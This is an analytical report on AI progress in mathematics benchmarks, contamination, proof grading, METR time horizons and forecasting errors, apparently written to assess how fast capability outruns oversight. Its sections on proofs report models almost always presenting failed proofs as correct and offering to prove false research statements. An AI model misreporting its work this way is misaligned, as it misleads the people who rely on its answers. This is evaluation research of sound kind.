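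In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, 50 harder problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author did a few weeks of research and condensed the result into a question with a checkable answer. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 13% later that year. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in early 2026.

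OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which caused a dispute. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Some mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch admitted it should have been more open, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

When Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3, the model scored only about 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests several innocent explanations. OpenAI may have given the model better software tools or more computing time, and OpenAI tested it on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. A developer's score and an independent one can differ by a factor of two or more on nominally the same test.

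Unlike its competitors, OpenAI can still see all 290 private problems in the first three tiers and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI. It can also see 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch withholds the rest so it can compare scores on the two groups. GPT-5.4 Pro did somewhat better on the lower-tier problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but on Tier 4 it did better on the problems Epoch had withheld, and neither difference was statistically significant.

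The benchmark also contained many faulty problems. OpenAI noticed more errors than it expected while testing its models, and Epoch began an audit, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems and asking mathematicians to review them. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4 alone, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

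These errors had remained for up to 19 months in a benchmark that experts had written and vetted. The GSM8K paper estimated an error rate below 2% for its school problems. The difference supports the idea that good tests become harder to write as models improve. But AI models also helped find the errors, so in this case better models made oversight both harder and easier.

Scores from before and after the correction are not strictly comparable, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the stored answer is wrong. Epoch AI had already found a similar error in January 2026, when it discovered that its grading program had rejected correct answers from five versions of OpenAI's models on one Tier 4 problem.

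For a rough estimate of how large the effect could be, suppose that all 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 had wrong stored answers. A perfect mathematician would then have scored 31 out of 50, or 62%, on the old version and 100% on the new one. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would be about 61% of the highest possible score, so much of the apparent jump to GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% on the new version could come from the correction. The 5% at launch would still be only about 8% of the highest possible score, so the correction can't account for most of the rise since July 2025.

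The comparison has other problems too. Epoch may have removed unusually hard or unusually easy questions. In November 2025 it also raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold, because models kept reaching the old limit, and it retested only some recent models. Comparisons among models tested on the corrected version are more reliable. On that version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The latter score matches solving 40 of the 41 problems still private.

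Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, 14 months after its release. According to 量子位, the problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own. LLM Reference, a website that compiles published scores, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, from a test that Epoch began on 29 September.

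### Problems without known answers

Epoch had already started to replace its saturated tests with unsolved problems. It released the first set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in January 2026 and expanded it to 50 problems in July. Professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve these problems, so any solution would go beyond what they have achieved. To keep grading automatic, Epoch includes only problems whose solutions a program can check.

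One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns in which every entry is +1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but mathematicians had failed for decades to find one that works. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited a solution to Claude and three people.

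Counting such successes takes judgement. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that GPT-5.4 Pro had produced the first solution in the set, but Epoch later dropped that problem because it wasn't notable enough. Epoch also dropped two others because their checking programs might have failed to recognise correct solutions. It initially listed a problem about a symmetry group called M23 as solved by humans, because one of the solvers said nobody could sharply separate the human and machine contributions. In September 2026 it introduced a separate label for joint work. The set has no single score comparable with a percentage on FrontierMath.

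Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the second set, 68 important unsolved problems chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom from the hundreds left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each statement in the proof assistant Lean, and it gets one attempt with a budget of $300. Of the five models that Epoch tested, only Astra solved any problems. It solved two, a score of 3%, in the same month that it saturated Tier 4.

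Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various set-ups, which brought the number of problems it had solved at least once to five. One of the five concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different groups add up to the same total. Two examples are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of *n* such numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this in two of four attempts. Epoch excludes these results from the benchmark score because it tried some problems more often than others and spent over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

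The 3% probably understates how well Astra can do research mathematics, because Astra had to find each proof and also write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the ordinary proof could cite. A model might find a proof but run out of money before it finished the formal version.

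The table gives the dates and scores. A benchmark counts as saturated once the best score passes 90%, except for Tier 4, where the saturation date is the date of Epoch's declaration.

| Benchmark and release date | First best score | Latest best score | Time to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, March 2021 | 6.9% (2021) | 94.8% (2024) | About 3½ years |
| GSM8K, October 2021 | 55% on a sample (2021) | 99.7% (April 2026) | About 1½ years |
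| AIME, new problems yearly | Only the easiest problems (mid-2024) | Above 95% on problems 1–13, 69% on problems 14–15 (2025) | About a year for problems 1–13 |
| IMO, new problems yearly | Four of six problems (2024) | 35 of 42 points (2025); companies claim perfect scores (2026) | Unclear |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, November 2024 | Under 2% (2024) | 50%, before the correction (early 2026) | Not saturated at that score |
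| FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 | About 5% (2025) | 100%, after the correction (September 2026) | 14 months |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems, January 2026 | None solved | Several solved, some jointly with people | Not saturated |
| FrontierMath Erdős, September 2026 | 3% (2026) | 3% (2026) | Not saturated |

### Why the scores rose

Larger models alone would not have produced these gains. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They estimated that a model trained only to imitate worked solutions would need about 57,000 times as many to score 80% on GSM8K. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on MATH, which is even less practical, and concluded that the field needed new algorithms.

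One improvement came from having models write out their reasoning before they answer. A language model produces text one piece at a time, so a model that must answer the cookie problem immediately has to produce "6" in one step. If it first writes that there are 96 cookies, it only has to divide by 16. Cobbe and colleagues measured the effect with a six-billion-parameter model, which scored 20.6% when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it didn't.

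Hendrycks and colleagues had found the opposite a few months earlier. On the harder MATH problems, their models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering. A likely reason is that written steps help only if most of them are right. If a problem takes eight steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will get all eight right about 17% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 92% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn a poor score into a very good one.

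Developers improved that reliability with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer is known, and a program marks each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers. Nobody has to write out worked solutions, so developers can repeat this on a very large number of problems. The method has the same weakness as final-answer grading, because flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right number also earns a reward.

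Reinforcement learning seems to have helped with olympiad proofs too, even though they don't have a numerical answer to check. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company's 2025 olympiad model had received "very little IMO-specific work" and came from the same reinforcement learning system as its general AI agent, according to The Decoder (2025). If this employee's account is accurate, OpenAI reached a gold-medal score without needing a specialised mathematics system like AlphaProof.

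Models also improved because developers used more computation for each answer. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model, a *verifier*, to pick the best one. This raised the score about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Scores kept rising up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, probably because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highest.

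Using more computing still raises scores, but it costs more. First Proof (2026) is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems from their own work. In October 2026, it had 30 experts grade answers to ten new problems. Astra on its own solved seven for $36, and a system that used more computing to build on Astra's answers solved nine for $1,888.

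## What a mathematics score does and does not show

A model can score well on a benchmark because it can solve that kind of problem, or because the test problems, or close copies of them, were in its training data. Researchers call the second case *contamination*. GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021, and developers train models on text from all over the internet, so contamination could account for part of the rise in scores. Even a score that reflects real mathematical ability may reveal little about what the model can do in software or biology, and step 2 of the argument depends on inferring one from the other.

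### New versions of school problems

One way to detect contamination is to write a second test, as hard as the first, and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 word problems that people wrote without help from AI. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants a total profit of $24, so he must sell each share for $44.

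The comparison is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues asked for problems with the same spread of solution lengths as GSM8K, had a second group solve each one, and discarded any whose answers disagreed. That left 1,419 of 2,108 problems, and later checks removed about 200 more. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test may be slightly easier.

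Some models still did up to 8% worse on the new test than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families, which are mostly small models, scored lower at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K questions also tended to drop further, which suggests they had memorised some of those questions. But the leading models of the time scored about the same on both tests, and Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems. Contamination inflated some scores, but a drop of 8% is far too small to explain the rise on GSM8K from 55% to above 90%.

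For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on these variants than on the originals. Google's small Gemma2-9b, for example, fell from 87% to 79.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. They suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

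Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Their method doesn't treat 50 versions of one question as independent, since a hard problem usually stays hard when the names in it change. They also noticed that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. Once they allowed for this, about half of the eight effects were no longer significant.

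A result that isn't significant may still be real, and 21 of the original 25 models did better on the old questions than on the variants. But every model faced the same 100 questions, so one quirk, such as larger numbers in the variants, could have shifted all their scores in the same direction. The original results table also seems to contain a copying error. Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version have identical averages on four of the five variants, although they differ by 13 points on the old questions.

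A second experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues holds up better, though Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine it. Mirzadeh's team added a clause to the questions that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on such problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the study, scored 77.4%, compared with 96% on the original questions.

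These results are for models from 2024 and earlier, and the retest used the same models, so current models may not be as easy to distract. Still, the results show that a model can score 96% on tidy questions and fail when someone adds a detail that most schoolchildren would ignore. Real requests contain many such details.

### Contests newer than the models

Contests with new problems every year, such as the AIME, let researchers avoid most contamination. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on each new contest within hours or days, running each problem four times, and flags any model released after the contest.

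They also used the contests to check whether older scores were inflated because the problems were in the models' training data. A model might do better on the 2024 AIME than on the 2025 one only because the 2024 exam was easier, so they used human results to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 exam than this adjustment predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40% higher. The gap was much smaller for the Harvard-MIT tournament, a less famous contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data.

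The problems in new contests aren't always new either. Eight of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 had already appeared online in a similar form, though these were mostly easy. The highest scores also often belong to models released after the contest. GPT-5 scored 95% on the 2025 AIME, above the 84.4% that marks the top 1% of human entrants, but OpenAI released the model six months after the contest.

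The strongest evidence from MathArena avoids this problem. In December 2025 the team used models that were already available to enter the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates, and the official jury marked the proofs. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena team, a DeepSeek model working inside a program that helped it check and revise its proofs scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human participants. Nobody could have trained the model on these problems, and the jury read whole arguments, so neither memorisation nor lucky guessing plausibly explains the score.

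### Right answers and sound proofs

Nine months before the Putnam result, models looked far weaker when graded on proofs than their AIME scores suggested. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave each of 11 models four attempts at each of the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad. Two markers, who were former national-team members or had similar experience, independently scored each proof out of seven.

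The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5% and together produced one perfect solution in 168 attempts. Some of the failures seem to come from training on final answers. QwQ correctly found that the solution to one problem was every even number but gave the answer as 2, apparently because it had learned to end every problem with a single number. Other models checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held.

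Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their answers as correct. A marker can deal quickly with a wrong proof whose author admits it is incomplete, but has to check every line of one that looks finished.

By spring 2026 the scores were much higher. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports 95% for GPT-5.4 and 98% for GPT-5.5 on that year's US olympiad, after people reviewed all the marks. GPT-5.5 came out a month after the contest, so its score lacks MathArena's usual protection against contamination. The two papers disagree about the starting point. Petrov and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about 25% and list it as available before the 2025 problems became public, while *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the best earlier model just below 5%. The improvement within a year is very large from either starting point.

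Models have been slower to stop making false claims. The MathArena team took 87 statements from the summaries of recent research papers, altered each one to make it false, and asked models to prove it. For example, "every square is a rectangle" might become "every rectangle is a square." A model passes if it points out the error or admits that it has no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 only 38%, and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. GPT-5.4 could write nearly perfect olympiad proofs, yet it still offered to prove most of the false statements.

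The test is somewhat artificial, because a request to prove something implies that it is true. But mathematicians make such requests whenever they try out a conjecture, and the conjecture often turns out to be false. A student who asks for a proof of a false claim is even less likely than a mathematician to notice the mistake.

Models also do much worse when they must write every step in Lean. GPT-5.5 answered 74% of research questions that had a checkable final answer, but proved only seven of 41 research statements (17%) in Lean. As with the Erdős problems, the low score is partly due to the work of formalising the proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a test with a simpler formal language and a checker that tolerated small errors. On this test, only Gemini 3.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 could solve a meaningful share of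 the longer problems.

Two people or two models with the same score may also have solved the problems in different ways. In a 2025 review that xAI paid for, Epoch AI studied how xAI's Grok 4 solved mathematics problems. One AIME problem rotates the parabola *y* = *x*² − 4 by 60° about the origin and asks where the two curves meet in the lower right quarter of the plane. A student who notices that the rotated curve is also a mirror image of the original can look for the point on the mirror line and find it with a quadratic equation. Grok 4 and other models instead calculated the formula for the rotated curve and solved an equation with *x*⁴ in it.

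Both methods are correct, and the longer one is often safer for a model that rarely makes slips. But this means a contest designed to reward people's insight may reward a model for working accurately through a long solution. That ability probably helps with programming, which also involves long chains of exact steps, but it may help less with choosing which experiment to run.

### One trend across many tests

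If mathematics scores rose while everything else stood still, step 2 would be easy to reject. They didn't. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which Epoch AI publishes, combines many benchmarks in different subjects into one number for each model. It uses a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the tests are at the same time. In simplified form,

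score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* controls how sharply the score rises as capability passes difficulty. If *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50%. When *a* is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model two units below scores 12%. If enough tests overlap, the method can compare models that never took the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

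The index score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so Astra's score does not mean that it is a third more capable than GPT-4.

Such a trend is good evidence that newer models are better at most of the things benchmarks measure, but poor evidence that one of those abilities causes another. A child's height and vocabulary both increase with age, though neither causes the other. Developers train each new model on more mathematics, code and science, so scores in all three would rise together even if training in one did nothing for the others.

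A single index also hides differences between subjects, and it can include only abilities that have a benchmark. MathArena uses a similar method to fill in results for tests a model hasn't taken, so its headline average for the best model, which rose from 45% to 84% in a year, is partly an estimate.

### Training on mathematics alone

To find out whether learning mathematics helps a model with other subjects, researchers have to train it on mathematics alone. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did so in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first compared more than 20 existing, openly available reasoning models. Most of those that had improved greatly in mathematics had improved less in areas such as science questions, coding, planning and following instructions.

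Those models differed in many ways besides their training in mathematics, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics problems, some by imitation of worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities.

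This supports step 2 more than the first comparison suggests, because reinforcement learning produced much of the recent progress. Practice at checking one's work and backing out of dead ends could plausibly help with a physics question or a faulty program. But Qwen3-14B is much smaller than a frontier model, and the study also measured the other subjects with tests that a computer can administer. Success on those tests doesn't show whether mathematics training makes a model better at guiding a beginner through a laboratory procedure.

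### Time horizons

A model that answers hard questions may still be unable to finish a long piece of work. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, measures this ability with a metric called the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model completes nearly all five-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and almost none that take a day, its horizon is about an hour. Task length is the time a person needs, so the model may finish a one-hour task in minutes.

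METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting date.

| Period in METR's January 2026 estimates | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The shortest doubling time is based on the fewest models, so one or two unusual results can change it a lot. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute later gave doubling times of about four months.

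METR's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time, and few people would hire an assistant who failed that often. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that METR's data fit a pattern of exponential decay, in which a model has the same chance of going wrong in each minute of work. Under this pattern, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, about what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person just under four hours and 99% of tasks that take about ten minutes. Margondai and colleagues put the 80% horizon at roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon, lower than the roughly one third that this formula gives.

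High reliability matters less to an attacker who can try again than to a company that wants to leave a model to do its accounts. If each attempt to break into a network has a 10% chance of success and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A defender who notices the first attempt can lower those odds. But a model too unreliable for most jobs could still be dangerous, and the 50% horizon may be a better guide to that danger than the 99% one.

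METR's measurements now have the same problem as saturated benchmarks. In May 2026 it listed the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Too few of the tasks take people that long. METR can fix this only with longer tasks, which can take weeks to time because a skilled person has to complete them.

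The tasks are also a poor sample of work in general. They come mainly from fields where success is easy to define, and few require dealing with colleagues or handling equipment. According to Margondai and colleagues, METR found broadly similar doubling times in nine benchmark domains. But a model can improve at the same rate in two fields and still be much weaker in one of them. If its horizon is 16 times shorter in one field than in the other and both double every seven months, the weaker field is four doublings, or 28 months, behind. That delay could be very useful to people who have to prepare safeguards.

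### Uneven abilities

The unevenness matters most for safety in laboratory biology. Models answer written questions about biology well, and companies added safeguards partly because they feared that models might help beginners make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) directly tested whether that knowledge helps in practice by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. The participants tried to carry out a series of procedures that together resemble the steps needed to build a virus.

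Four of the 77 people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 in the group without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate procedures, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

With so few successes, the trial could have missed an important effect. A rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere between 9 points worse and 6 points better with AI, so the trial cannot rule out that AI nearly doubles a beginner's chances. A very large effect is unlikely for the models and users tested, but the trial did not cover the stronger models of 2026 or people who already have training and need help with only one difficult step.

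Physical work in general seems to lag. Stanford's 2026 *AI Index*, cited by Margondai and colleagues, reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Abilities are uneven within mathematics too. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes Kangaroo, a middle-school contest with many picture puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72% on it and 78% on a set of much harder text problems, the reverse of what we would expect from a person. Models often seem to turn a picture into words and lose the detail they need.

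Soon after the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, warned against reading too much into contest results (quoted in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought that models would struggle with research for the same reasons they struggle with many other jobs, including difficulty with long-term planning and consistency, and a shortage of training data. But he said developers might solve some of these problems soon.

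His comparison of timescales allows a rough test. Going from 90 minutes to three months of full-time work takes about eight and a half doublings. If each doubling takes four months, models that had just mastered olympiad problems in July 2025 would not have reached three-month problems until spring 2028. Yet by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved several Erdős problems that had been open for far longer. The time people spend on a problem is evidently a loose guide to how hard it is for a machine. A model can solve some research problems through a search or a combination of known results that no person happened to find.

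This doesn't refute Litt. Astra failed at most of the Erdős problems it tried, and solving a problem someone else chose is only part of research. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists making conjectures and explaining ideas among the skills that MathArena doesn't measure. Margondai and colleagues argue that people keep an advantage in long projects and in knowing when they are wrong, but they add that this advantage has been shrinking on one benchmark after another. Developers can improve a weak area once they have a way to measure it, so particular gaps may close while AI's abilities may well stay uneven overall.

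### What step 2 can claim

Step 2 is the claim that rapid progress in mathematics indicates gains in capabilities that matter for safety. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that a high mathematics score is enough to show that a model can do dangerous things. Models with excellent scores have produced supposed proofs of false theorems, and models from the summer when AI reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad made no clear difference to how well beginners performed in a laboratory.

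It is easier to defend the narrower claim that mathematics shows what reinforcement learning can achieve when a program can check the result and a model can practise millions of times. Finding security flaws closely fits these conditions, since an attack on a test computer either works or fails, and a developer can reset the computer and try again within seconds. Growing a virus does not, because each attempt takes days and uses real materials. Fast progress in mathematics is therefore a better reason to expect fast progress in hacking than in biology, even if no mathematical skill transfers directly to hacking.

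Even this version supports only an expectation, which researchers still have to test for each ability. The cyberattack tests at Britain's AI Security Institute are better evidence about hacking than any olympiad score, and a laboratory trial with 2026 models would be better evidence about biology. Mathematics results are most useful where such tests don't exist yet, because they can help researchers decide which ones to build first.

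## Forecasts of mathematical progress compared with results

Institutions plan for the progress they expect. Suppose a regulator needs three years to write a rule and expects AI models to gain some dangerous ability in five, so it waits two years before starting. If the models gain the ability in two years, the rule will be three years late, even if the officials work as fast as they planned. If forecasts were too slow about as often as too fast, regulators would be early about as often as late. Forecasting errors therefore support the claim that capability is outrunning oversight only if people repeatedly expect slower progress than they get. People have mostly underestimated AI progress in mathematics, but some well-known forecasts about AI in general predicted faster progress than occurred.

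### The 2021 forecasts for MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped create the MATH benchmark, started a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The entrants came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Entrants gave a probability for each range of scores, under a scoring rule that paid best when they reported what they really believed.

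When the forecasts were made, the best model scored 6.9% on MATH. The entrants predicted that a model would score more than 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt considered very fast progress. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that a model reached 50.3% on 30 June 2022, about three years sooner than the entrants expected.

| 30 June | Forecast | Best score by then | How early models reached the forecast score |
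|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | On the day itself |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | One year |
| 2024 | 31% | At least 69.6% | Two years |
| 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% | Two to three years |

Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its results came out on the day of the first deadline. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. The error in years is a fairer measure because a single day hardly affects it.

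Steinhardt had also extended the forecasters' trend to about 80% by 2028. OpenAI's o1 passed that score in September 2024, more than three years early. A version of GPT-4 that could run code had already scored 84.3% in 2023, but the forecasting question ruled out calculators, as the original exams do.

The entrants may have forecast poorly because they were careless or because Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express. To check this, Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, a score Minerva reached in 2022.

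Forecasters did much better once they had seen the jump. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecast for June 2023, and the score of 69.6% was slightly below his median. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) finds that the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about as well. An institution that updates its plans every year would have recovered from the first miss fairly quickly, unlike one that had committed to a four-year plan in 2021.

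### The odds of an olympiad gold medal

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting many kinds of events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts gave it 8.6%.

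An event with a probability of 8.6% should happen about once in 12 tries, so one such event is weak evidence against the experts. But both the experts and the superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH and on two language benchmarks, MMLU and QuALITY. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But one improvement in language models can raise all four scores, so the results look more like one large surprise than four separate ones.

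Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how suddenly AI will advance, publicly bet on whether an AI system would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. The system had to exist before the contest and keep to the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky declined to require that it be open source, because he was forecasting technical ability. Christiano later agreed that he had lost.

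Christiano worked out in advance how much the result should count. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so if an AI won gold, someone who had trusted them equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won gold, that person should trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (0.92/0.84). Some readers thought a single question deserved much less weight than this, and Christiano agreed that neither forecast was very careful. Yudkowsky won the bet, but he had not predicted a gold medal, since he also thought AI could easily fail to win one.

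Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the olympiad's hardest problem, and no model solved the hardest one in 2025, the tiling problem. He had said that gold without the hardest problem would change his mind less. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* called medals a "fickle metric" because the score needed for gold depends on how the human contestants do. Whether a forecast of gold comes true also depends partly on which problems the organisers choose.

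Metaculus forecasters were closer, but they had several more years of evidence. In March 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was 2026, with the middle half of the probability between 2025 and 2028. Their question was stricter than Christiano's because the winning system had to be open source. The models that reached gold in July 2025 were not open source, so the question remained unresolved. A month later, the Metaculus forecast was 15 August 2026.

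A second question, on Metaculus, was *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*. In March 2025 the median answer from 15 people was 21 November 2025. By 4 July, days before the contest, the forecast date had moved later, to 10 January 2026. Two companies then reached gold with models they hadn't released. A regulator interested in what companies can build would have needed a forecast that included unreleased models, while one interested in what the public can use still had some time.

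### Forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes as a three-year project to collect forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 it asked about the difficult programming problems in the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

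A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the test was tiny. The hard section had 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. The four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 did much better than any one of them, but added only two problems to the number that some AI model could solve. The experts' forecast was still about five years too late on the question they answered, but this result alone is weak evidence for a claim about AI progress in general.

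A later question about time horizons used a larger set of tasks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest task that a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). While the survey was open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

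The median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability until 2030. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, which is less than six months if each doubling takes four months and less than ten if each takes seven. The 2030 forecast therefore implies a sharp slowdown. The experts may have good reasons to expect one, but an institution that plans around 2030 is relying on that slowdown.

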